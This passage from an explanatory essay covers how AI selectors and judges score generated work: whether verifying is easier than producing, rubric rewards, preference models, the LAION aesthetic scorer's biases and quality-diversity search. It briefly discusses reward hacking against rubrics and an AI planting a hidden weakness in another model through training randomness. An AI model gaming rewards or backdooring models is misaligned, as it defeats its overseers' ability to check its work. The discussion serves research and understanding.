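Weaver is consistent with this analysis, because it improves the selector instead of using more samples to make up for a bad one. However, a selector that works well now may work less well as the models producing the answers improve. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models check one another's answers. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from a fairly weak model but only 17% of those from a much stronger one. The weak model made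 some obvious errors, such as contradicting itself. The strong model tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which made the result look right.

When GPT-4o checked answers to a group of fairly easy mathematics problems, the difference in accuracy between two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model fell from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. Checking added at most 10 points for strong generators. This is some evidence against the idea that selectors become more important as generators improve. A better generator makes fewer errors, and the selector catches a smaller share of them unless it improves too.

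### The case that judging is easier

Whether selectors can keep up depends partly on whether judging is easier than producing. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that it usually is. He defended a strategy in which AI systems do most of the work of alignment research while people concentrate on evaluating it. This would save no effort if evaluating a piece of research took as much work as doing it.

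Leike's examples begin with computer science. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems are hard to solve even though checking a proposed solution is quick. Judging also seems easier than producing in everyday life. A spectator can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play, and a customer can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Employers spend much less time assessing their staff than the staff spend working.

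Leike also cites academic review as evidence that judging is easier than producing. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed on acceptance 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees recognised good research, since they might share the same prejudices.

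Leike doesn't claim that judging is always easier than producing. For example, it is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't evaluate them without laboratory equipment, and Leike notes that low-quality products often flood such markets. This suggests that bad candidates may also become common when candidates are easy to generate and the people choosing have no reliable signal of quality.

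In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, carried the idea over from judging to training. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. Verification is at its most useful when five conditions hold:

- everyone agrees which solutions are good
- checking one takes seconds
- many can be checked at once
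- the verdict tracks quality closely
- solutions can be ranked by how good they are, not just passed or failed

A puzzle such as fitting 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon meets all five conditions, but a poem about winter fails the first and probably the fourth.

Wei supports the law by observing that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, but also notes that hard-to-verify benchmarks have difficulty becoming popular. The sample therefore leaves out many of the tasks that would test the law. The mechanism is still plausible, because a training method needs some signal of which outputs to reinforce. If the law is right, the availability of good selectors also affects which abilities generators acquire, before anyone builds a pool of candidates and chooses from it.

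Wei also describes cases where checking is harder than producing. Someone can propose a diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy could take years. Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes it trivial to grade a competition problem, and a good set of tests makes a program nearly as easy to check. But someone has to write the key or the tests first, and has to decide what counts as a good answer while doing so.

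### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, denies that verification is easier in general. The appeal to P and NP covers only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that most problems are like that. Writing a program that eventually stops is a counterexample. It's trivial to write one, such as a program that prints one word and ends, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it stops.

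Whether judging is easier than producing matters a great deal to anyone who wants to delegate work to AI. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces a large difference between the worldviews of Wentworth and Paul Christiano, who both work on alignment, to this question. Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify. If they are, delegation would be viable in a deep and general sense, but if not, a person who delegates may receive work with serious flaws and never notice them.

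One answer to Wentworth is that judging can be easier than producing and still be hard. A person who cannot find the flaws in a refrigerator would have even more trouble building a better one. Another answer is that a client doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. If the client can't tell whether a contractor's program stops, the client can send it back and ask for one that obviously does.

That second answer seems right for honest contractors. It is less convincing if the contractor wants to deceive the client, because a program can look as if it obviously stops but contain a trick. Leike accepts that adversarial cases may be much harder to evaluate. An AI system could plant a hidden weakness in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know of this attack would miss it. Leike also leaves open whether reviewing code is easier than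 writing it when the reviewer isn't allowed to run it.

Leike's remedy is to help the reviewer. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike explains that when another model points out a possible bug, confirming it is much easier than finding it would have been. This probably helps a good deal, but confirming every bug the model reports doesn't show that there are no others.

The two sides are closer than they seem, since both can agree that judging is easier when feedback is easy to get and nobody is trying to fool the judge. But best-of-N puts some pressure on the judge even when nobody intends to deceive, because choosing the highest score among 1,000 candidates also favors candidates that the judge overrates.

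### Many acceptable answers

The number of acceptable answers also affects whether judging is easier than producing. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares producing an answer to throwing a dart at a board. When more answers are acceptable, the board is bigger and easier to hit, but its exact edge may still be hard to describe. Likewise, a writer can produce one acceptable poem without being able to say which of 50 borderline poems are acceptable.

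As with the haiku filter, random guessing with a perfect checker takes about $1/p$ attempts, where $p$ is the fraction of possible answers that are correct, so producing is easy when $p$ is large. When there is only one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can check a proposed answer by comparing the two, so checking can't be much harder than producing. Checking can still be easy when there are many correct answers. For example, there are infinitely many odd numbers, but you can recognize one by its last digit.

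The difficulty of judging depends on how clear the boundary is between what to accept and what to reject, and how close to it the judge has to work. An editor who wants any publishable poem can ignore the borderline cases and take one that is plainly good, but choosing the best of 1,000 means comparing the top few, which may differ only slightly. As generators improve and most candidates become acceptable, more of the judging consists of these close comparisons, which require taste.

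Chandak and colleagues also show how much a reference answer helps a grader, though no such reference exists for a new poem. On hard mathematics questions, they measured how closely automatic graders agreed with a reliable rule-based one, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 judging answers unaided, while a model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 when it could compare each answer with the correct one.

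### Can a model judge what it cannot produce?

Judging is easier than producing in at least one clear case. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Finding one can be very hard, but checking one only requires following the route. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a small language model to prefer Hamiltonian cycles over other routes. On new networks, the model preferred the right route about 99% of the time, but it produced no Hamiltonian cycles when asked to generate them.

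For less tidy problems, judging often seems to draw on the ability to produce. Zhou and colleagues noticed that models often checked an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing the two solutions. On hard problems, the checker had made mistakes in its own solution in 39.1% of the cases where it wrongly rejected a correct answer.

Models that produce better answers also tend to judge answers better. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 language models by the quality of their answers and again by how well they judged other models' answers. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.97 on a set of difficult, mostly technical requests and 0.84 on a more open-ended set. Both rankings used GPT-4o's judgments as the standard, so a model that shared its preferences would have done well on both. The researchers also discarded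 more than half of the comparisons because GPT-4o's verdict changed when they swapped the order of the answers. The discarded comparisons are probably the close calls where taste matters most, so the study provides little evidence about those cases.

Researchers can also use facts to test whether judging is easier than producing, because they can control how often a model sees each fact. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. (They use "generation-verification gap" in a different sense, to mean that a model is better at checking answers than at giving them.) The models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could state it. With enough further training, most became good at both and the difference largely disappeared.

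The same pattern appeared in commercial models. When asked for the score of a professional basketball game from 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When shown a score to judge, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Models were often poor at both producing and judging winning lottery numbers, which receive little lasting coverage. They were good at both tasks for recent stock index prices, which many pages repeat. Davidson and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data, so they inferred the models' exposure to each topic from how widely people write about it.

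So even for one model and one kind of question, whether judging is easier than producing depends on what the model has seen. This makes a general answer to Leike and Wentworth's dispute unlikely, and suggests that a language-model judge is most useful on material that is partly familiar to it. Its verdicts may be of little use on a topic it has barely seen, and on a thoroughly familiar one it could have given the answer itself.

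In the same experiments, models trained to replace an old answer with a new one began to give the new answer but still accepted both as true. If standards behave like facts in this respect, a magazine's judge that was retrained on a new editorial policy might still approve poems under the old one. Asking the judge what the policy was would not reveal the problem, because it would state the new policy. However, Davidson and colleagues did not test standards or tastes, and they point out that aesthetic quality is hard to measure objectively.

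### Formal proof

Most of these difficulties with judging disappear in formal mathematics. A mathematician writes a statement in a precise language such as Lean, and a program checks every step of a proposed proof. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as the exception to their ceiling because the checkers produce no false positives. If a generator finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts, then 100,000 independent attempts will almost certainly include one, and the checker will accept it and reject any invalid proofs, however persuasive they are.

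The checker doesn't test whether the statement is the one the mathematician meant. Suppose someone wants a proof that for every number there is a larger prime, but accidentally writes that for *some* number there is a larger prime. The generator can answer that 3 is a prime larger than 2, and the checker will correctly accept the proof. Such mistakes are harder to spot in complicated definitions, and writing down exactly what one wants can take as much work as producing it.

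Even a faithful statement may not be worth proving, so someone has to decide whether the theorem matters. If the generator finds five valid proofs, someone may also want the one that explains why the theorem is true, but the checker accepts all five. It is the most reliable selector in this section, yet it reflects very little of anyone's values, because its users express theirs mainly through the statements they give it.

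## How is taste turned into a score?

The magazine can't state what it wants from a winter poem as precisely as a mathematician states a theorem, so someone has to turn its preferences into a score. They can write down the criteria or learn them from people's judgments of particular poems.

### Writing the criteria down

The haiku fitness function was a weighted sum of measured features, and its programmer had to write code for each one. That is easy for syllables and very hard for meaning. A rubric keeps the sum but replaces the code with questions in ordinary language, which a language-model judge answers. In the version used by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, each criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$, and the judge returns $c_j = 1$ if the response meets it and 0 if not. The score is

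$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Gunjal and colleagues gave "essential" criteria a weight of 1.0, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3. A "pitfall", something the response should avoid, got 0.9. With those weights, a rubric for the winter poem might produce these results:

| Criterion | Weight | Poem A | Poem B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a surprising image of winter | 1.0 | yes | no |
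| Avoids stock phrases about snow | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Last line changes how the first one reads | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Names a time of day | 0.3 | no | yes |
| **Score** | | **0.66** | **0.66** |

The poems tie because 0.7 and 0.3 add up to 1.0. The selector therefore counts a good ending plus a time of day as worth exactly as much as a surprising image, even if an editor never meant that. Even with the rubric, the judge needs taste to decide whether an image is surprising.

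Another option is to show the judge all the criteria and ask for a single overall grade. This worked best in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. It avoids hand-picked weights, but then nobody can look up how much the ending counted.

To turn a rubric into a reward, developers have the generator produce several responses to the same prompt (16 in this case) and score each one. They then adjust the generator to make responses with above-average scores more likely.

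A constitution is a more general set of written criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces rubric rewards back to Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. Constitutional AI applies one fixed list of principles, written by people, to every task. In its second stage, a language model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a principle. These comparisons train a preference model, which then produces the scores.

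### What rubrics have achieved in training

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations that physicians wrote rubrics for. They held out 1,000 conversations for the comparison below.

| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge gives a grade from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge grades against a reference answer | 31.7% |
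| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Rubrics clearly beat unguided grading. Rubrics written by a language model did about as well as those written by physicians, but only when the model could consult a reference answer, so much of the expertise was already in that answer. A generic rubric for all prompts, with items such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which may favour models trained on them, but rubric training also gave a relative gain of up to 7% over unguided grading on GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science exam.

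Medical answers are easier to grade than poems because they have facts to check. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) applied rubrics to open-ended writing. For each request, a language model proposed 15 to 20 qualities the text should have, merged them into five to eight, and described the levels of success for each. The writing model received the rubric before it started. On a benchmark of 1,000 writing requests, the score of the smaller of two trained models rose from 0.68 to 0.86 overall and from 0.64 to 0.84 in literature and art.

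The results depended on how the rubric was made. When a model wrote the whole rubric in one go, the first stage of training scored 0.719, no better than the 0.725 from the same training without a rubric. With a rubric made by the longer procedure, it scored 0.816.

Four human experts also preferred the trained models. Their average score for the smaller model rose from 0.55 to 0.71. The experts used the same criteria and scale as the automatic judges, so their scores are evidence that the judges applied the criteria sensibly, but not that the criteria describe good writing.

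### When the rubric is satisfied and the reader isn't

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with rubric rewards from a fairly accurate judge, then asked three leading models to compare its answers with the original model's. The three chose the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% when they weren't.

The trained model's answers had become more complete, by about one point on a seven-point scale, but had lost 2.9 points for conciseness, 1.1 for relevance and 0.9 for factual correctness. This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. It is easy to list what a good answer should include but hard to list every way it could go wrong. The poem rubric above has the same problem, since a poem could have a surprising image, a clever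 ending and a time of day and still be long and dull.

No human readers took part in the comparison, and models judging without a rubric have biases of their own. Mahmoud and colleagues also didn't try rebalancing the rubrics, so they can't be sure that the imbalance caused the decline.

A weaker judge caused a different problem by increasingly marking criteria as met when they were not. This judge was GPT-4o mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used as the judge in their experiments. Early in the medical training, all three reference models rejected 39% of the criteria it had newly marked as met, and by the end they rejected 65%. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The weaker judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only one half of a two-part criterion.

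Developers have tried several ways to improve scoring with rubrics. *RARE* (2026) describes methods that revise the criteria during training, because a fixed rubric can't distinguish between responses once they all satisfy it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports a study by Chen and colleagues in which combining exact checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. For a poem, exact checks would cover little more than the number of syllables and lines.

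### Learning a score from comparisons

Many readers who can't say what makes a poem good can still say which of two they prefer. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each candidate has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

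Suppose 70% of raters prefer poem A. The scores that fit this best satisfy

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85.$$

An even split would give a gap of 0, and a 99% majority a gap of about 4.6.

Liu and colleagues point out in their statistical survey that only the gap between two scores has meaning. Scores of 0.85 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as 100.85 and 100. From comparisons alone, then, the magazine can learn which poem is better, but not whether either is worth printing. An editor who wants the selector to be able to reject all 1,000 poems has to get a minimum score from somewhere else.

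To score poems that nobody has compared, developers take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and replace it with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the model until the differences between its scores match the raters' choices. The model has to infer from those choices which features earned the preference. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The preferred answer names Cyril Ramaphosa, notes that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. A person can guess that being up to date mattered most, but the data would fit equally well if the rater liked long answers or polite caveats.

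Because it gives each poem a single shared score, the formula also can't distinguish disagreement about taste from indecision. If 70% of people firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, the gap is 0.85. It is also 0.85 if everyone finds the poems nearly equal and each person would pick A seven times out of ten.

The model also can't represent every pattern of group preference. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C about 84% of the time. Real groups may not behave this way. If three equal groups of readers rank the poems A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The model's best fit gives all three poems the same score, even though no reader thinks they are equally good.

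### What happens to the other 40%

Suppose that 60% of the magazine's readers prefer poem A, which is melancholy, and 40% prefer poem B, which is funny. A's score is then about 0.41 higher than B's. A selector that takes the top score will return A every time, provided both are in the pool. If it chose in proportion to readers' preferences, it would return B 40% of the time.

Training on the same scores can have a similar effect. Developers multiply the usual penalty for drifting from the generator's original behaviour by a setting $\tau$. The best solution makes each output's probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\tau}$. If the generator started out equally likely to write A or B, the results are:

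| Penalty setting ($\tau$) | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

Engineers usually introduce this penalty to keep training stable and to stop the generator from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. But it also determines how much the output reflects a minority's taste. At $\tau = 1$ the generator happens to reproduce the readers' split, and with a weaker penalty it writes almost no funny poems.

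Always choosing A can be reasonable. If the magazine will print only one poem and doesn't know who will read it, A pleases 60% of readers, while choosing at random in proportion to preferences pleases only 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The case for B gets stronger when the choice repeats. A magazine that prints a poem every week and always applies the same score will never print a funny one, and 40% of its readers will be disappointed every time.

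### Scores that allow for different tastes

One reply is to give each reader their own score. The magazine could please everyone if it knew which poem each reader preferred, but in practice the selector has to guess. In this example, it must guess correctly more than 60% of the time to beat sending everyone A. Poddar and colleagues, in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), infer a user's type from a few of their earlier choices and adjust the reward model to fit. On data where users disagreed, their models predicted preferences more accurately than a single shared reward model. Much of that data came from simulated users with neatly opposed preferences, who are probably easier to tell apart than real readers.

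Personal scores also have drawbacks. A selector trained only on what pleases one person may learn to choose work that flatters them, as a later section describes. Readers who each receive a different poem also have less to talk about together.

Distributional reward models keep a single selector but have it predict a range of scores for each candidate. This distinguishes a poem that everyone finds fairly good from one that half the readers love and half hate, even if both have the same average score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell developed this approach in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They proved that when raters differ in ways that aren't recorded in the model's input, ordinary reward learning in effect ranks candidates by Borda count. This voting rule adds up how many rivals each candidate beats on each ballot, without measuring how strongly people prefer one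 to another.

They tested their method on data in which some raters judged how helpful an answer was and others judged how harmless it was. The predicted ranges revealed the conflict between the two standards, and a cautious selector that favoured answers with a good worst case was less vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model).

Neither approach settles what to do when people disagree. A magazine that knows its readers are split 60–40 between two poems still has to decide whether to alternate, follow the majority, or look for a third poem that nobody minds. Caution makes sense when an answer could be harmful, but in poetry it would favour whatever offends no one.

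### Whose taste did the LAION scorer learn?

So far the raters have appeared only as a percentage, but for one influential scorer we know a good deal about who they were. LAION, a German non-profit, published a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web. Buschek and Thorp calculate in *Models All The Way Down* that looking at each image for one second would take a full-time worker 781 years, so LAION trained a model to score them. The model predicts how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" (Schuhmann, *LAION-Aesthetics*, 2022).

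Its training ratings came from three places:

- About 250,000 photographs from dpchallenge.com, a photography contest site whose members rate one another's pictures. Buschek and Thorp found that the 50 most active reviewers had written more than 7.5 million reviews. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe.
- About 176,000 ratings of AI-generated images by members of online communities for AI art. The dataset's creators warned that a "handful of users" had supplied most of them.
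- Ratings of about 15,000 logos. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, report that 18 volunteers provided these.

LAION then scored the 2.3 billion images that had English captions. About 600 million, roughly a quarter, scored 5 or higher, and only 12 million scored 6 or higher. Schuhmann writes that the team behind the image generator Stable Diffusion trained its first version on the images that scored at least 5. Buschek and Thorp say that Midjourney, another image generator, also used this subset to fine-tune its results.

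Schuhmann, who founded LAION, also influenced the scorer by choosing which model to release. Some of the models he tried predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but he chose a simpler one because he found its ranking of the images more appealing. The scorer therefore reflects his judgement as well as thousands of people's ratings.

Taylor and colleagues checked which images the scorer rates highly by running it on two art collections. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, and none of those came from the museum's African, Oceanian, Islamic, Egyptian or Greek and Roman departments. This may partly be because those departments hold many three-dimensional objects, and the scorer gives flat pictures higher scores. But its scores also differed greatly among paintings. It gave at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted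 Paris street scenes, and to one of 762 by Picasso. None of almost 5,000 abstract paintings reached 6.

Each picture in the photography ratings had about 200 votes, and the researchers who first collected them kept the whole spread. They noticed that pictures which divided the voters tended to be unconventional. The LAION scorer learned only from the averages, so nothing in its training distinguished a daring photograph from a mediocre one if both averaged 5. Voters also judged each picture against its contest's theme, and pictures on unpleasant themes such as fear tended to get lower marks. Pooling all the contests therefore trained the scorer to rate frightening pictures lower.

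The scorer matters mainly because developers used it to decide what an image generator would learn from. The selection took place before the generator was trained, so it affects the result when a user later asks for a picture of a street, even though no scorer is running.

### Do judges track preferences that people don't share?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides unusually detailed evidence on disagreement between raters. Twenty-five people judged each of 500 pairs of responses to 50 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, such as for a motto or a metaphor. Most preference datasets have only a few raters per item, which is too few to distinguish a close call from a real division of opinion.

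The researchers then checked how well automatic scores matched the raters' average preference. When GPT-4o was the judge, the correlation was 0.24 across all 500 pairs but only 0.03 on the most disputed 65% of them. For the most accurate of six reward models, the correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.17.

Some of this fall was inevitable. If people are evenly split, the average of 25 votes is partly chance, and no judge can predict chance. But a much cruder score held up better. Jiang and colleagues also scored each response by how predictable it was to an ordinary language model. For one such model, the correlation was 0.46 on all pairs and 0.32 on the disputed ones. (Raters' liking for familiar text may help explain this.) So the averages on disputed pairs were still partly predictable, in a way that GPT-4o's scores didn't capture.

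Disagreement among raters lowered GPT-4o's correlation far more than closeness in quality did. When the researchers kept only the 60% of pairs that raters found most similar, the correlation fell only to 0.18. The effect of disagreement is a problem for anyone who wants a language-model judge to stand in for a divided audience, though GPT-4o is now an old model and newer judges may do better.

The study by Jiang and colleagues is better known for its claim that the generators all produce similar responses. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the responses appeared to form two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* In the set of original responses they re-analysed, 90% used the river, but only 3% used weaving, and the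 rest used many other images. They also found that different prompts could make responses more varied. Their criticisms don't concern the study's results about judges, and a selector with unusual taste still has few alternatives to choose from when 90% of the candidates use the same metaphor.

### Hume's qualified judges

When people disagree, perhaps some of their opinions should count for more, as David Hume argued in his 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste". He accepted that beauty depends on how people respond, but denied that everyone's response is equally good evidence. He thought a good critic needs good sense, a delicate perception of detail, practice, wide experience comparing works, and freedom from prejudice, and he defined the standard of taste as the "joint verdict" of such critics.

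Hume illustrates delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel and both call it good, except that one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap.

On this view, the magazine should care more about who its raters are than how many it has. The photographers on dpchallenge.com had practice and had compared thousands of pictures, which meets two of Hume's requirements. But most of the active ones came from a few similar countries, so they may well have shared prejudices that more votes would only reinforce. The AI-art images mostly had one rating each, so most had no joint verdict. LAION asked people how much they liked an image, but a good critic can recognise that a work is excellent without enjoying it.

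One objection is that we need to know which poems are good before we can tell which critics are. Hume replied that whether someone has practice or good sense is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. He also pointed to works such as Homer's, which have pleased readers across many centuries and cultures. Neither reply helps much with a thousand new poems, because no physical evidence can show which critic is right about them, and the magazine can't wait two thousand years to see which ones readers still enjoy.

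Hume also accepted that some differences remain even among good critics. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and none of these preferences is a mistake. How a selector should handle a 60–40 split therefore depends on its cause. If the 40% who like the funny poem have read a lot of poetry and the other 60% almost none, Hume would side with the 40%. If the two groups differ only in temperament, there is no correct verdict for a single score to represent.

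### Value capture

Hume's problem is how to find a good standard, but the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is concerned with what a standard does to the people who use it. In "Value Capture" (2024), he describes someone with rich and subtle values who enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, usually a number. They then base their decisions on the number instead. For example, a person buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring about steps, or a researcher sets out to understand something and ends up caring about citations.

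Value capture differs from a selector's mistakes because it removes the independent judgement people need to discover that the score is wrong. If the scorer overrates long poems, an editor can notice that those poems are dull and correct the scorer. But an editor who has come to think of a good poem as one that scores above 0.9 won't notice the problem.

Nguyen accepts that numbers are useful. They are easy to compare and to share between strangers because they leave out context. The danger is that a person or a small community adopts a measure that someone else designed for another purpose, and stops adjusting its values in light of its own experience.

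Something like this may have happened with the LAION scorer. Schuhmann presented it as ongoing work and asked for volunteers to improve it. Taylor and colleagues found that researchers have since used it to evaluate new image generators, and that one group *defined* the aesthetic quality of a generator's output as the percentage of its images that score above 6.5. This doesn't show whether those researchers' own taste changed, but anyone who improves a generator by that measure will move it towards Cortès and away from Picasso, whether or not they mean to.

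A written rubric has some protection against this, because an editor can read it and object to a line, whereas a reward model outputs only a score. But to object, the editor has to keep an independent view. One way would be to read a few of the rejected poems every month without looking at their scores.

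## What changes when a search keeps many different winners?

The magazine could ask for the best melancholy poem, the best calm one and the best funny one, and let the editor choose among them, instead of always printing the top scorer. Quality-diversity search similarly keeps the best candidate of each of many kinds. This gives people a choice, but researchers originally developed it because a search guided by its score sometimes never reaches its goal.

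### When the score points the wrong way

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's 2011 article "Abandoning Objectives" uses a maze to show how a search can fail when it keeps only the best-scoring candidates. A simulated robot has to find the exit and is scored on how close it gets in a straight line. Suppose a dead end stops one metre from the exit, behind a wall, while the real route first leads ten metres away. A search that keeps the best-scoring robots and makes altered copies of them will soon have only robots stuck in the dead end. A copy that sets off along the real route finishes farther from the exit, so the search discards it. Researchers call an objective like this *deceptive*.

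Lehman and Stanley's remedy, *novelty search*, ignores the score and rewards a robot for ending up somewhere new. A common measure is the average distance $d$ from the new result $x$ to the $k$ most similar earlier ones:

$$\text{novelty}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d(x, x_j).$$

Once a dozen robots have finished in the dead end, another that finishes there scores almost nothing, while a robot that gets a little way along the real route scores highly. The search spreads through the maze until some robot happens to reach the exit. In *Evolve to Inspire*, Inch, Chaiyapattanaporn and colleagues (2025) credit the 2011 article with showing that this kind of search can work better than following the objective.

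Novelty search still needs someone to decide what counts as different. Lehman and Stanley compared the places where robots finished in a maze. If they had compared speeds, the search might have produced robots that circled the starting point at many different speeds. Novelty alone also works better for mazes than for poems, because a robot can finish in only a limited range of places, while a search for new strings of words can keep producing worthless ones indefinitely.

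### Keeping the best of each kind

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, brought the score back without letting it decide everything. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, works as follows:

1. The user chooses a score and one or more *descriptors*, which are features that sort candidates into kinds. Dividing each descriptor into ranges or categories makes a grid.
2. The program generates some candidates at random, puts each in the cell that matches its features, and keeps the highest scorer in each cell.
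3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes an altered copy of the candidate there.
4. It measures the copy's features and score.
5. If the copy's cell is empty, or the copy outscores the occupant, the program stores the copy there. Otherwise it discards the copy.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until it runs out of time or money, then returns the whole grid.

In one of Mouret and Clune's examples, a program searches for fast robots and sorts them by height and weight. It compares a tall, heavy robot only with other tall, heavy robots.

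For the magazine, the descriptors could be mood and form. Suppose the grid looks like this after a few hundred poems:

| | Haiku | Sonnet | Free verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melancholy | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Calm | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Funny | 0.62 | (empty) | 0.70 |

The program picks the calm sonnet and has the generator rewrite it, which produces a funny sonnet. The new poem scores only 0.48, but the program keeps it because the cell for funny sonnets is empty. Next the program rewrites the melancholy free verse and gets a melancholy haiku that scores 0.89. The program discards this haiku, even though it outscores every poem in the calm and funny rows, because the melancholy haiku already in the grid scores 0.91. Best-of-N would have returned only the 0.93 poem.

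Researchers usually measure progress by the *QD score*, the sum of the scores in all the cells. The funny sonnet raises it from 6.53 to 7.01. The score rises when the search finds a better poem of an existing kind or the first poem of a new kind. It depends on the judge and the grid, so it can't show that either was well chosen.

### Differences that nobody named

Mouret and Clune describe the candidates in the grid as diverse "at least according to the dimensions of the feature space". The qualification matters because a biased scorer can still reduce variety in other features. Suppose half of the magazine's candidates are about the city and half about the countryside, and the scorer gives countryside poems an undeserved bonus of half a standard deviation. If 100 poems compete for each cell, and the two groups are otherwise equally good, a countryside poem will win about 78% of the time.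 On average, two of the nine winners will be about the city. The grid protects funny poems from a scorer that prefers melancholy, but it doesn't protect city poems. Their share will probably keep falling, because the program makes new poems by rewriting the winners.

The magazine could add setting as a third descriptor, which would double the grid to 18 cells. It might then want to protect rhyme, point of view and period as well. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, point out that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of descriptors. Ten descriptors with three values each would need 59,049 cells. No magazine could fill that many cells or read the results, so somebody has to decide which differences to leave unprotected.

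Human values therefore enter this kind of selector through both the score and the descriptors. The score defines what makes one funny sonnet better than another, while the descriptors define which kinds of poem deserve a place regardless of score, much as a quota does. Someone could agree with every score in the grid and still object that the grid sorts poems by form rather than by whose lives they describe.

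Some descriptors have little to do with values, though. An engineer may sort robots by height only because a tall robot could be a useful starting point for a better short one. Mouret and Clune report that in one experiment MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than separate searches did, and this kind of borrowing between cells is one likely reason. A magazine might likewise keep limericks it doesn't plan to print because they could lead to better ones.

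### Picbreeder: people do the choosing

Picbreeder, a website launched in 2008, let visitors breed pictures. Each picture came from a small neural network that computed the colour of every point from its position. A visitor picked one or more parents from a set of pictures, and the site produced altered offspring. Visitors could publish a result for others to continue from, which spread the work among many people instead of tiring out one. They chose by whim, with no score or grid, and the variety came from the differences among them.

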